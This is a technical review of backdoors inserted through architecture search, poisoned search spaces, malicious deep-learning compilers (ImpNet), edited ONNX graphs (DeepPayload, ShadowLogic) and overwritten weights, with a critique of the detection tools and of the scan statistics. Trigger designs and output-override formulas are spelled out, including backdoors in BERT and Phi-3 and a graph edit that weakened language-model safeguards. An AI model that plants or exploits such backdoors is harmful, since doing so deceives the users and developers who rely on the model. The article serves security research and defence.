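An architecture can be easy to attack even if nobody intended it to be. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* compares architectures from ten search methods with seven hand-designed ones, including ResNet and VGG. Pang, Xi and colleagues trained them all the same way and tested them against five kinds of attack.

The searched networks generally did worse. On CIFAR-10, a standard method for making adversarial examples fooled them more than 90% of the time when the target was the second most likely class, and more than 75% when it was the least likely. In the second test, over 300 of 1,000 images fooled seven of the ten searched networks, while fewer than ten images fooled all seven hand-designed ones. The difference in group size may explain part of that gap.

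Backdoors in the weights also worked better on searched networks. TrojanNN, which optimises the trigger and the weights together, succeeded nearly 100% of the time on most of them with CIFAR-10 and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. Giving random labels to a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training images reduced the searched networks' accuracy by about four points more than that of the hand-designed ones. The searched networks were also more vulnerable to an attack that tries to identify which images were in the training data. On CIFAR-100, this attack did little better than guessing against the hand-designed networks. Its average score against the searched ones was more than 0.05 higher, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

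The proposed explanation is that searches favour networks that learn quickly, because most methods save time by judging candidates after little training. The selected networks tend to have a smooth error surface and gradients that vary little between inputs. Before training, this variation was more than 100 times smaller in the searched networks than in the hand-designed ones. These properties make it easier for training to adjust the weights and for an attacker to work out how to change an image.

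EVAS applies the same idea to the attack by selecting architectures against which a trigger generator should learn quickly. The evidence for the general explanation is mostly correlational, and the ten methods are not independent tests because they share a similar search space. However, architectures drawn at random from the space were not consistently vulnerable, unlike those selected by a search. This supports the explanation because it suggests that the selection matters, not just the available operations.

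The researchers also tried to build safer networks by making cells deeper and using fewer skip connections. Both changes reduced the vulnerability somewhat, but made the search less efficient or the networks less accurate.

### Poisoned search spaces

An attacker could also tamper with the list of operations that someone else's architecture search uses. Childress and colleagues describe an attacker adding building blocks with dormant triggers, which the search then selects. They cite Pang and colleagues, who didn't carry out such an attack.

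*Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search* (2021) tests search-space poisoning as a way to make the search produce poor networks. The attacker adds operations that work badly to the list used by ENAS, a method that samples small networks from one large graph. This requires no knowledge of the task or the training data. The attack has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor.

The simplest version adds many copies of the same bad operations. According to a follow-up, *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search* (2021), the resulting networks had error rates above 80%, but the attack needed up to 300 bad operations, or 50 for each good one. The follow-up calls this ratio unreasonable and aims for 1:1 or lower. Even at that ratio, an ordinary accuracy test would reveal that something was wrong.

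A block that works as a normal convolution on clean images but contains one of Langford and colleagues' trigger detectors would be harder to notice. The search would not select against it, so many copies could end up in the finished network. A detector that has to read raw pixels would still need a route from the input to the block, which an ordinary cell might not provide. However, the list of operations is short, and a developer can check the code of each one before the search begins, which is much easier than inspecting the irregular network it produces.

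## A compiler that adds the backdoor after training

A developer who has checked the model definition, the search space and the trained weights still has to compile the model into a program for a particular chip. The compiler rewrites the entire graph. *ImpNet* (Clifford et al., SaTML 2024) showed that a malicious compiler can use this step to add a backdoor after training.

### From graph to machine code

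*Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026) divides the work of compilers such as TVM into three stages. First, the compiler checks that the model is valid and stops if it isn't. It then rewrites the graph repeatedly, starting from a high-level form that TVM calls Relay. The early rewrites suit almost any hardware, while the later ones are for a specific chip. Finally, the compiler generates machine code.

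Many rewrites merge operations so that the processor has to move less data. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give an example from TVM, which replaced two operators with one:

$$\frac{(0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}} \;\rightarrow\; 0.1x + 0.2$$

The two sides are algebraically equal, but the compiled graph has different nodes from the original. Comparing the graphs node by node would therefore show differences even if the compiler had not added a backdoor.

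The outputs don't match exactly either. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6.

Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish three standards for a compiled classifier. The strictest requires the same scores as the original for every possible input, the next requires only the same predicted class for every input, and the weakest requires the same class for every input in a finite sample. They compiled three image classifiers with three compilers, on a CPU and on a graphics processor, and ran 100 test images through each version. Some scores differed in every case, by less than one millionth, but the predicted classes always agreed, so the compilers failed the strictest standard and met the weakest. Nobody can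 test the middle standard directly, because there are too many possible inputs.

Agreement on a sample is weak evidence that the compiled model matches the original, even on ordinary inputs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ProCerDCL* that if compilation changed the prediction for 1% of inputs, a random sample of 100 would miss the problem 37% of the time. Childress and colleagues say, without giving figures, that people rarely recheck a deployed model against the one they validated.

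### Thompson's login program

The precedent for an attack through the compiler is Ken Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a C compiler that he had altered to recognise the source code of Unix's login program. When it compiled that program, it added a second password that would let him log in as any user.

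Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the alteration. To hide it, Thompson used the fact that the C compiler is written in C and compiles its own new versions. He added a second alteration that recognised the compiler's source code and inserted both alterations into the compiled result. He could then delete both from the source, and each new version would still contain them as long as someone compiled it with an infected version.

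Deep learning compilers raise the same problem as Thompson's compiler, because the user inspects the model definition but runs the compiler's output. Thompson wrote that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs. But a deep learning compiler translates models, not its own source code, so it can't pass a backdoor on to its next version as Thompson's did. The malicious code has to stay in the compiler's source, where a reviewer could read it, unless the attacker distributes only a binary or has also infected the ordinary compiler that builds it.

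Thompson also knew which program he wanted to alter, whereas a malicious deep learning compiler may receive any model. *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System* (Schneier, 2022) reproduces a comment by Ross Anderson, a co-author of *ImpNet*, explaining that the compiler has to recognise what sort of model it is processing, such as one for images or text, and choose a suitable trigger. A targeted attack also requires knowing what each output means. That is easy for an attacker who distributes a specific compiled model, but a general-purpose compiler may receive a model with ten unnamed classes. Clifford and colleagues' method has no step for working out what those classes mean.

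### Where ImpNet adds its branch

Clifford and colleagues changed a Python function in TVM that handles the whole model, so that it adds the backdoor to the Relay graph just before TVM converts the graph into its operator-level form. At this point the graph still has a clear input and output, so the attacker can easily connect a detector to the input and replace the output. Later stages optimise the added operations along with the rest of the model. The researchers had TVM compile the entire model into a single binary, because its other mode leaves a readable graph for the runtime to interpret.

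The trigger is a pattern of repetition. The attacker chooses a mask $s$ of $M$ zeros and ones. The backdoor activates if, for some value $A$ and some starting position $\Delta$, the input $x$ satisfies:

$$x_{i+\Delta} = A \quad \text{exactly when} \quad s_i = 1, \qquad i = 1, \dots, M$$

The repeated value must appear in every position where the mask has a 1 and in no others. The table gives an example for the mask 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.

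| Part of the input | Result |
|---|---|
| 7, 3, 5, 7, 2, 7 | Activates, with A = 7 |
| 4, 9, 9, 4, 8, 4 | Activates, with A = 4 |
| 7, 3, 7, 7, 2, 7 | Doesn't activate, because of an extra 7 in third place |
| 7, 3, 5, 7, 2, 6 | Doesn't activate, because the last 7 is missing |

None of this involves learned weights. Judging by the names of the compiled functions, the added code cuts the input into overlapping windows, uses subtraction and equality tests to compare each window with the mask, and checks whether any window matched. The result $q$ is 1 if one did and 0 otherwise. The graph then combines the model's real output $y$ with an output $m$ that the attacker has stored:

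$$y' = (1 - q)\,y + q\,m$$

If the real output is (0.9, 0.1) and the stored one is (0, 1), the user receives (0.9, 0.1) without the trigger and (0, 1) with it. Multiplying a number by 1 and adding 0 leaves it exactly the same, so the branch itself doesn't change the scores for clean inputs. This attack forces a chosen answer, unlike Langford and colleagues' multiplication by zero. Retraining can't prevent the attack if the user compiles the new weights with the same compiler.

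An attacker who contributes only the code for a new chip can't use this insertion point, because that code runs later. The code would have to add the backdoor to the operator-level form instead. Clifford and colleagues also designed a version for that level, in which two parallel processes race to write the output and the malicious one finishes last if the trigger is present. It didn't work, because TVM ran the two processes one after the other. They attribute the failure to a missing feature in TVM rather than to the design, but they haven't demonstrated a working version.

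### Triggers in text and images

For text, the repeated value can be the word "and", and the spacing between its occurrences forms the trigger. In the preprint's example, a classifier detects harmful content in a threatening passage. Adding one comma, which counts as a token, changes the spacing, and the infected classifier then reports no harmful content. Another version inserts characters that look like spaces but make the tokenizer replace the affected words with a token meaning "unknown". This works with any text, but the odd characters are easier for a defender to notice.

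For images, Clifford and colleagues use a 10×10-pixel mask with a separate set of bits for each of the three colour channels. They pick an area with little contrast and change some of its values by a single brightness level, a change that people can't see. In their example, the patch is on a tabby cat's front foot, and the infected model labels the cat as a lion.

They measure how hard a trigger is to guess in bits of entropy, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. The text trigger has seven gaps of one to nine tokens each, so there are $9^7$ (about 4.8 million) combinations, or slightly over 22 bits. (The paper says seven is the number of "and"s, but the preprint's example has eight, with seven gaps between them.) The image trigger has 300 values of one bit each, so there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations.

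The chance of accidental activation has to be estimated separately from the number of guesses. If a very common word makes up one word in 20 and words occur independently, the chance of finding it in all eight required places, from any given starting point, is at most $(1/20)^8$, or about one in 26 billion. Words in real text are not independent, especially in lists, so the researchers also searched Wikipedia for the text trigger and found no matches. They don't make clear whether they searched only for "and" or for every word that could form the pattern. An accidental match for the image trigger is far less likely.

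### Success rate and cost

Clifford and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% and no loss of clean accuracy for both images and text. They name BERT, an older language model, as one of the models they infected, but don't name the image classifier or say how many inputs they tested.

The scores are perfect because an exact match always sets $q$ to 1, and the graph then always replaces the output. The tests confirm that the altered compiler works, but they don't measure how often a trigger would reach the model intact. The paper calls the effect on running time and resource use negligible but gives no figures.

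Clifford and colleagues opened the infected BERT binary in Ghidra, a reverse-engineering tool from the US National Security Agency, to see how visible the backdoor was after compilation. The program's overall structure had not changed, but one function called three additional functions, which added about 600 lines to roughly 12,000. The added functions had descriptive names, but an attacker who distributes the binary could rename them, and Ghidra had already given generic names to 114 other functions. In the preprint, the researchers called detection from the compiled model intractable. In the final version, they called it intractable in general but possible for someone who already knows the precise attack.

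Other researchers have made compiled models easier to read. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022), which appeared in the same month as the *ImpNet* preprint, introduced BTD, a decompiler that recovers a model's operators, connections and parameters from its binary. Its developers could recompile the recovered models. *NeuroDeX* (2025) extends this approach to more kinds of operators and hardware, partly by using language models to interpret the code. A defender who has the original model could compare it with the recovered one. The tools may not recognise ImpNet's equality tests, which are unusual in a neural network, but a block of code that fits no known layer would be a good reason to investigate.

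### Which attacks are visible at which stage

*ImpNet* maps 24 places in the pipeline where an attacker could insert a backdoor and 24 where a defender could look for one. A chart shows whether each of ten attacks would be absent, detectable, hard to detect or undetectable at each of the defender's 24 places. It also marks where an attack is present but becomes detectable only later. The attacks include DeepPayload, which alters a finished binary, and Subnet Replacement, which changes a model's parameters at runtime through the operating system.

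The table lists six of the attacks and gives their insertion points from Clifford and colleagues' chart. The last column follows from the order of the stages.

| Attack | Where the attacker inserts it | What a defender would still find clean |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Original training data | Model definition, compiler |
| Checkerboard detector | Model definition | Training data, compiler |
| Handcrafted | Trained weights | Training data, model definition, compiler |
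| ImpNet | Compiler, while optimising the graph | Training data, model definition, trained weights |
| DeepPayload | Finished machine code | Everything up to and including the compiler |
| Subnet Replacement | Parameters at runtime | Everything up to and including the compiler's output |

Clifford and colleagues conclude from this that some backdoors, including ImpNet, can be reliably detected only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. For ImpNet, that means reading the compiler's source code or examining the graph right after the malicious step, and a user who downloads a compiled model can do neither.

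No inspection of an earlier stage can find ImpNet. The claim about later stages is less certain because it rests on a general argument and on one binary examined with one general-purpose tool. ImpNet is hard to detect in the binary because compilation removes most of the structure that a reader would recognise, but better decompilers can restore some of it.

### What "blackbox-undetectable" assumes

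A black-box tester can choose the model's inputs and see its outputs, but can't look inside. Clifford and colleagues call ImpNet undetectable to such a tester because it doesn't change the model's outputs on clean inputs, and because the trigger is too rare to occur in test data and too hard to find by searching.

The last part holds for the image trigger but not for the text trigger. A tester who knows that the attacker uses seven gaps of up to nine tokens needs at most 4.8 million guesses, which would take about 80 minutes at 1,000 short texts per second. The researchers say only that 22 bits are enough to stop "a casual defender". In practice, a tester wouldn't know the number or maximum length of the gaps, or even that the trigger consists of repetition. The search would therefore take much longer, but the protection would depend as much on the tester not knowing these details as on the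 number of combinations.

Such a search isn't feasible for the 300-bit image trigger. A tester can't approach the trigger gradually either, because a patch with 299 correct values has no more effect than a patch with none. Trigger inversion fails for the same reason. Neural Cleanse, for example, needs small changes to the input to produce small changes in the output, which guide its search.

The argument also assumes that the tester never obtains an attacker's input. To use the backdoor once the model is deployed, the attacker has to submit the trigger, so anyone who stores the inputs will have a copy. Adding a little noise to the stored image would change the prediction from lion back to tabby cat and show that something was wrong.

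### The defences the researchers considered

Clifford and colleagues reason about existing defences but report no measurements. Filtering the training data finds nothing because the data contains no trace of the backdoor, and repairing the weights leaves the compiled branch untouched. STRIP, a filter that blends incoming images with clean ones, would probably miss the trigger because blending changes the pixel values, which switches the backdoor off. The predictions for the blends would then vary as they do for a clean image.

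Metamorphic testing checks a compiler by changing a model in ways that shouldn't affect its results, then compiling both versions and comparing their outputs. It finds ordinary bugs but would miss this backdoor, because an infected compiler adds it to both versions. Their outputs would agree even if a test input contained the trigger. A cryptographic signature shows who released a compiled model, but that doesn't help if the person used an infected compiler without knowing it.

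Random noise and JPEG compression could disable the published image trigger, though they would somewhat reduce accuracy. The researchers expect an attacker could design a sturdier trigger. They also suggest running the model twice on each input, once with a little noise, and treating very different answers as a warning. This doubles the computation. The two runs must also be separate, because a malicious compiler that handled both as one program could put the backdoor in that program. The preprint called the overhead crippling, but the final version says the method may suit applications that need high assurance.

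Compiling each layer separately would keep the compiler from connecting the model's input directly to its output. But the infected first layer could still copy the trigger into its own output for the next layer to pass on. Using different compilers for different layers would make this harder but give attackers more compilers to target.

A line-by-line review of the compiler's source code could find the malicious function. Automated security scanners would miss it because they look for errors such as buffer overflows, and the added code contains none. According to the paper, manual reviews have become rare as compilers have grown more complex.

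Clifford and colleagues conclude that only provenance can reliably stop the attack, meaning assurance about where every part of the model came from and what each tool did to it. They urge people who use models in safety-critical systems to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that outsiders cannot verify. They also ask compiler teams to review contributions more strictly, even if this means supporting fewer chips. Their argument is sound in that no single inspection covers every stage, but Anderson summarizes what needs assurance as "in short, everything", which gives a developer with limited time little idea of where to start. The preprint was more specific and called for formally verified compilers, which come with a mathematical proof that the output does what the input specifies. Such a compiler exists for C.

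### Verifying compiler output

*TensorRight* (Arora and Lu, 2025) makes some progress towards such proofs. It proves that individual graph rewrites preserve a model's meaning for arrays of any size and any number of dimensions, and tests its system on rules from XLA, Google's compiler. This would expose an incorrect rule, but ImpNet doesn't rely on one. It adds its branch in a separate step, which a compiler can contain even if all its official rules are correct.

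A more direct check compares the graph before and after compilation. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) presents Scalify, which uses rewrite rules to collect equivalent forms of a graph and checks whether two graphs belong to the same collection. It verified the very large language model Llama-3.1-405B within minutes on an ordinary machine. It also found five previously unknown bugs in two of Amazon's frameworks and detected 17 of 19 bugs known from earlier studies.

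A graph with ImpNet's branch isn't equivalent to the original, so a check of this kind should reject it, however rare the trigger. But the defender would need a trustworthy copy of the graph from after the malicious step, and an infected compiler could supply a copy from before that step. The check also covers only the graph, so it wouldn't detect changes made while generating machine code.

Other methods compare the outputs of the original and compiled models. The statistical test by Li and colleagues runs both models on random variations of an input until it can show that they disagree no more often than a chosen limit. At 95% confidence, a limit of one in 1,000 takes at least 3,000 variations without a disagreement. Of 840 checks at that limit across two compilers, 817 passed, 4 failed and 19 were inconclusive. Li and colleagues stress that passing doesn't show that the models agree on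 every input. A model with ImpNet's image trigger would pass almost every time, because random variations practically never contain the trigger.

Companies that build compilers mostly look for accidental errors. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google tests the version of XLA for its own chips with artificially generated programs and records of real workloads, while AI agents write more tests and draft repairs. This work has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and another 103 findings are under review. Some compiler bugs corrupt results without producing an error message, so the output needs checking even when no one has tampered with the compiler. Chen and colleagues also found that an attacker can prepare a model so that rounding by such a compiler activates a backdoor.

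### Evidence of use

Neither Clifford and colleagues nor Childress and colleagues identify a confirmed case of an attacker using a deep learning compiler to insert a backdoor. Both mention the malicious dependency in PyTorch's nightly builds in 2022, but neither says that it altered any models.

The hidden branches that Protect AI, a company that scans public model files, found are better described as suspicious than as confirmed compiler-level insertions. Childress and colleagues describe them both ways, calling them the first confirmed insertions outside the laboratory in one passage and unconfirmed in another, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them. A scan of a saved file also can't show whether a compromised tool added a branch or someone edited the file afterwards.

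Ordinary compilers have been attacked before. In 2009, a virus infected the compiler for the Delphi programming language, according to a programmer's blog post (jpluimers, 2016, *Ken Thompson*).

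## Editing the exported model file

An attacker who edits an exported model only has to change one file and get someone to use it, whereas ImpNet requires getting malicious code into a compiler. The source code, training data and compiler can all be clean. The attacker might repost a well-known model under a similar name, break into the account that publishes it, or replace the copy inside an app.

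Training has finished by this stage, so the attacker can read the weights and test the altered model before releasing it. If nobody is likely to retrain the model, the trigger detector can also rely on particular weights, as the one by Küchler and colleagues does.

### What an ONNX file holds

An ONNX file contains a list of operations from a standard catalogue, the learned numbers they use, and the names of the model's inputs and outputs. Each entry in the list gives the names of the data it reads and writes, and matching names form the graph's edges. For example, if one entry writes "scores" and another reads "scores", an edge connects them.

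The table shows how such a file could describe the six-node classifier introduced earlier, including the trigger detector and the bonus for class 2. A real detector would need several entries.

| Operation | Reads | Writes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | input, $W_1$, $b_1$ | a | None |
| ReLU | a | b | None |
| Linear layer | b, $W_2$, $b_2$ | scores | None |
| Trigger detector | input | signal | Added |
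| Add 100 × signal to class 2 | scores, signal | new scores | Added |
| Softmax | new scores | probabilities | Used to read "scores" |
| Argmax | probabilities | class | None |

The edit changes only one of the original entries and leaves the twelve learned numbers the same, so the attacker needs neither training data nor source code. The software that runs the file carries out any valid list of operations and has no record of which ones the developer intended.

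Other formats that store a graph, such as those of TensorFlow, CoreML and OpenVINO, have the same weakness. A safetensors file holds only arrays of numbers, and the user's own code supplies the operations, so the file can't contain an extra branch.

### DeepPayload

In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) added a backdoor to finished models taken from mobile apps. They recovered the graph from the model file, attached a trigger detector and a switch, and rebuilt the file, which could then replace the original in the app. Clifford and colleagues' chart places this attack at the machine-code stage, but the .pb and .tflite files that Li and colleagues describe still list a model's operations, so in practice the attack is closer to editing an ONNX file.

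The switch replaces the model's real output with one that the attacker has stored, using the same arithmetic that ImpNet's branch later used. The value that turns it on or off is:

$$c = \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$$

Here $x$ is the detector's result, and $c$ is 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In the paper's example, the attacker wants a model that tells cats from dogs to output "dog" with a probability of 0.99 whenever a red warning icon is in the picture.

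The paper gives the threshold as 0.5, but its formula switches at 0. If $x$ is a probability, as the paper also describes it, even a value of 0.02 would activate the backdoor. The working version presumably subtracts 0.5 from $x$ first.

The detector is a small neural network that Li and colleagues trained separately on a public dataset altered to show triggers in many positions and sizes. It can therefore recognise a real object in front of a camera, which an exact-match detector like ImpNet's could not, but it makes mistakes. On photographs from 30 users, it found 89.3% of the regularly shaped triggers, and 97.4% of its alarms were correct. The abstract gives a success rate of 93.5%, but the 89.3% is closer to what other papers call the attack success rate, because it is the share of triggered images that set off the backdoor.

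In tests on five standard models, including ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, the backdoor added less than two milliseconds of running time and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4%. The switch returns the original output when $c$ is 0, so the lost accuracy probably comes from clean inputs wrongly detected as containing the trigger.

Li and colleagues also examined 116 Android apps that used deep learning and found 54 in which they could easily replace the model. Some were finance or medical apps, and the models' uses included face authentication and traffic-sign detection. An attacker would still have to get the altered app or model onto someone's device.

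### Overwriting weights inside existing layers

An attacker can also modify a finished model without changing its graph. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) with the Subnet Replacement attack, which ImpNet's chart includes. As Childress and colleagues summarise it, the attacker overwrites a few filters in a trained image classifier so that they form a hidden network one channel wide. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on ImageNet and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2%.

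Childress and colleagues discuss this attack among architectural backdoors and call the result a hidden subgraph, but the attacker adds no operations or connections. A layer with 64 filters still has 64 after the attack, though some contain different values. The backdoor is therefore in the weights, and retraining from scratch would remove it. A defender could detect the change by comparing the weights with the developer's copy, but not by comparing only the operations and connections.

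### ShadowLogic

In October 2024, HiddenLayer, an AI security company, published ShadowLogic, a method that adds a trigger check and an override to a model's saved graph. The company demonstrated it on three kinds of model, using ONNX files. DeepPayload had done much the same three years earlier, although HiddenLayer presents the technique as new.

| Model | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, an image classifier | A pure red pixel | The model answers "tench", a kind of fish |
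| ResNet | A picture that the model recognises as a German shepherd | The model answers "Pomeranian" |
| YOLO, an object detector | A person and a cup in the same scene | The person disappears from the results |
| Phi-3 Mini, a small language model | The word "ShadowLogic" in the prompt | A fixed sentence replaces the answer |

The published thresholds for the red-pixel version work out to a red value of at least 250, a green value of at most 2 and a blue value of 0, on a 0–255 scale. A single such pixel anywhere in the picture triggers the backdoor. HiddenLayer tested the altered model on 11 ordinary pictures and on a copy of each with a red square in the corner. The model classified the ordinary pictures as before and labelled every copy as tench. Eleven pictures are too few to show how often red objects in ordinary pictures would trigger the backdoor.

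The graph overrides the model's answer by multiplying the detector's output by a constant and adding the result to the class scores. HiddenLayer writes that it set this constant to 0, but that would leave the scores unchanged. The 0 must be the position of "tench" in the list of classes, and the constant must be a large bonus added to the score at that position.

The German shepherd version has no secret trigger, so anyone who tests the model on German shepherds will see the fault. A user who checks only overall accuracy might miss it, because ImageNet's standard classification task has 1,000 classes and failing on one of them lowers accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

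The YOLO backdoor suits a live camera because a person can trigger it by carrying a cup into view. Like the GoogLeNet backdoor in Langford and colleagues' user study, it looks for its trigger in the model's results instead of the image. It combines the class scores for small, medium and large objects and checks whether "person" and "cup" are both detected. HiddenLayer reports no loss of performance but offers a video as evidence rather than measurements.

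Backdooring Phi-3 takes more steps because a language model generates one token at a time. The backdoor activates if every token of the trigger phrase appears somewhere in the prompt. As described, this check ignores order, so a prompt could activate the backdoor by accident if the trigger is a long phrase made of common words. The prompt's tokens are available only at the first generation step, so the backdoor writes a marker into the model's cache, which also keeps track of the next planted token.

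The planted sentence says the model has been jailbroken, but this edit only replaces the model's output text. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) reported that a graph edit weakened the safeguards in two small language models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.2.

HiddenLayer also claims in its first post that the backdoors survive fine-tuning, without testing this. Childress and colleagues cite the same work when they credit ShadowLogic with surviving "full ImageNet retraining", but the post describes no retraining.

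### Conversion and fine-tuning

HiddenLayer published its own tests the following August. In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) asked ChatGPT to add a backdoor to the PyTorch definition of a small classifier that decides whether a photograph contains a person. If the four pixels in the top left corner are pure red, the added code replaces the model's scores with 100 for "not a person" and −100 for "person".

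They converted the model to ONNX, then to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for running models quickly on its processors. The backdoor worked in all three formats. Because it started in the source code, this tested whether a design-time backdoor survives export. An extra branch added to an ONNX file would probably survive conversion to TensorRT too, since the converter receives the same kinds of operation.

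For comparison, Ring and Divyanshu made a conventional backdoor by fine-tuning the original model on data in which 30% of the pictures of people had a red square added and were labelled "not a person". They then fine-tuned both backdoored models on clean data.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| ShadowLogic | 76.77% | 100% |
| ShadowLogic, after clean fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
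| Conventional backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Conventional backdoor, after clean fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The first row is the baseline for the others. Even without a backdoor, the model gave the attacker's answer for 36% of the triggered pictures. After fine-tuning, the model with the conventional backdoor gave that answer no more often. Ring and Divyanshu describe the backdoor as more than halved and expect longer fine-tuning to weaken it further, but by this measure fine-tuning had already removed its effect.

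The conventional backdoor also performed poorly. It lowered clean accuracy by more than nine points and worked about three-quarters of the time, while Gu and colleagues' BadNets attack on handwritten digits almost always succeeded and barely affected clean accuracy. A stronger version might have lasted longer.

ShadowLogic's 100% result doesn't depend on the comparison. The added code discards the real scores whenever it finds the trigger, so changes to the weights can't affect the outcome. The experiment, run on one small model, confirms that the code works as written. The results come from HiddenLayer, a vendor whose post ends by recommending its own scanner.

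The test also kept the same two classes throughout, whereas users often adapt a model to a new task by replacing its last layer. The override in HiddenLayer's ResNet acts on the original 1,000 class scores, so replacing that layer would probably remove the override too. Someone who copied only the weights into a clean model definition would leave out the whole branch.

### Files that run code when loaded

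ONNX has a reputation as a safe format because opening an ONNX file doesn't normally run a program. But many PyTorch models use pickle, a format for saving Python objects that can also store instructions Python carries out when it opens the file. Loading a malicious pickle file may give an attacker control of the computer before the model makes any predictions.

JFrog (2025), another security company, sorts model formats by when an attack can take effect.

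| Format | When the attack takes effect | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle-based files | On loading | Run code on the user's computer |
| TensorFlow and Keras files | On loading or during prediction | Run code on the user's computer |
| GGUF, a format for language models | During prediction | Run code on the user's computer |
| ONNX | During prediction | Change the model's output or leak data |

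An architectural backdoor in an ONNX file can use only the mathematical operations that the format allows, so it can make a camera miss a person but can't open a connection to the attacker's server. A check that blocks dangerous code on loading won't find it, because the backdoor contains no such code.

TensorFlow's SavedModel format blurs this distinction. According to Childress and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can add operations to an exported graph so that loading it runs shell commands. These operations target the computer and leave the model's predictions unchanged.

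Security companies use the word "backdoor" for both kinds of attack. In JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, it means code that runs when a model is loaded. There are confirmed cases of malicious code in model files. ReversingLabs, for example, found it in two models on Hugging Face that the site's scanners had not marked as unsafe. These cases are not evidence that anyone has distributed a model with a trigger detector in its graph.

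### How repository scanners look for extra branches

Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, has checked models on Hugging Face since October 2024. It labels suspected architectural backdoors PAIT-ONNX-200 in ONNX files and PAIT-TF-200 in TensorFlow files. Palo Alto Networks now publishes the database of findings, and its *Understanding Model Threats* describes an architectural backdoor as "typically a parallel path from model input to model output".

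It doesn't give the scanner's exact rule. A check based on this description would start at the model's input and follow the connections, looking for a route to the output that bypasses the main layers. Such a check needs neither the trigger nor test images. DeepPayload and the red-pixel version of ShadowLogic both contain a route like this.

Harmless models can contain a separate path from the input too, for instance if they combine two kinds of processing or take an extra input needed only near the end. Checking for such a path could also miss real backdoors. HiddenLayer's German shepherd backdoor reads the model's own class scores, so it has no separate path from the input.

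Palo Alto Networks sensibly advises users to inspect a flagged model in a viewer such as Netron and to contact its creator. But on the same page, the company states that a flagged model contains an architectural backdoor, which is a much stronger claim than the word "Suspicious" in the results.

Other companies look for the same threat. Ring and Divyanshu show HiddenLayer's scanner detecting the backdoor they made, and JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* lists hidden layers and conditional paths among the possible signs, but neither source gives an error rate.

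### What Protect AI's totals count

According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, the company's Guardian scanner had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025 and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" across 51,700 models. The total covers all types of issue, including code that runs when a model is loaded and archives that can write files where they shouldn't. Protect AI gives no separate figure for architectural backdoors.

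In their introduction, Childress and colleagues repeat the totals as if all 352,000 issues concerned "architectural-backdoor–like sub-graphs". Elsewhere in the survey, they correctly describe the issues as unsafe or suspicious findings in general. They also quote Protect AI as having "identified additional architectural backdoors". Protect AI used that phrase to introduce a sentence about extending the scanner from ONNX to TensorFlow, and did not go on to name a particular model.

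Flagged models have an average of almost seven issues each, partly because a repository can hold many similar files. For example, Hugging Face's page for one user's *poca-SoccerTwos* repository shows 25 suspicious files.

### The SoccerTwos flag

The survey's one named example is SoccerTwos.onnx, a 1.76 MB file that controls players in a simple football game. It comes from ML-Agents, the game-software company Unity's toolkit for training characters by trial and error. Hugging Face's *MLAgents-SoccerTwos* page shows the file in Unity's account, labeled "Suspicious". A Hugging Face employee uploaded it almost two years before the label appeared on the saved page. The same employee's personal account has another SoccerTwos.onnx, also marked suspicious, on the *ML-Agents-SoccerTwos-Bad* page.

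Similar models from unrelated people received the same label. Palo Alto Networks' *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* and *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* both record a PAIT-ONNX-200 finding from October 2024. SnowballTarget and Pyramids are also ML-Agents games.

These people probably didn't all plant backdoors in agents for toy games. They could all have used a compromised export tool, but a simpler explanation is that the scanner mistakes a normal feature of ML-Agents files for a backdoor. One candidate is the action mask, an extra input that specifies which moves are currently allowed. It acts on the scores for the possible moves, near the end of the graph, which creates a short path from an input to the output. Nobody appears to have confirmed that this is what the scanner detects.

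Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* shows the label still in use, on a model in Nvidia's account scanned on 27 July 2026. The result is again "Suspicious", with no description of a trigger or the suspect branch.

### Confirmed cases or suspicious files?

Childress and colleagues call these findings confirmed in one passage and only suspicious in another, and the cautious wording is right. For the confirmed cases, they cite Protect AI's description of the PAIT-ONNX-200 label. The current version, on Palo Alto Networks' site, explains what an architectural backdoor is and gives a hypothetical example of a bank whose model reads cheques. It doesn't name an infected model, a trigger or an attacker, and it doesn't support the survey's claim that the branches appeared only during export.

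To confirm a case, someone would have to produce an input that activates the branch and show that the branch was not part of the intended design, for example by comparing the file with a clean export of the same model. Küchler and colleagues scanned public ONNX files and found leakage between users, but it was unintended and had no trigger, so it is not a confirmed case.

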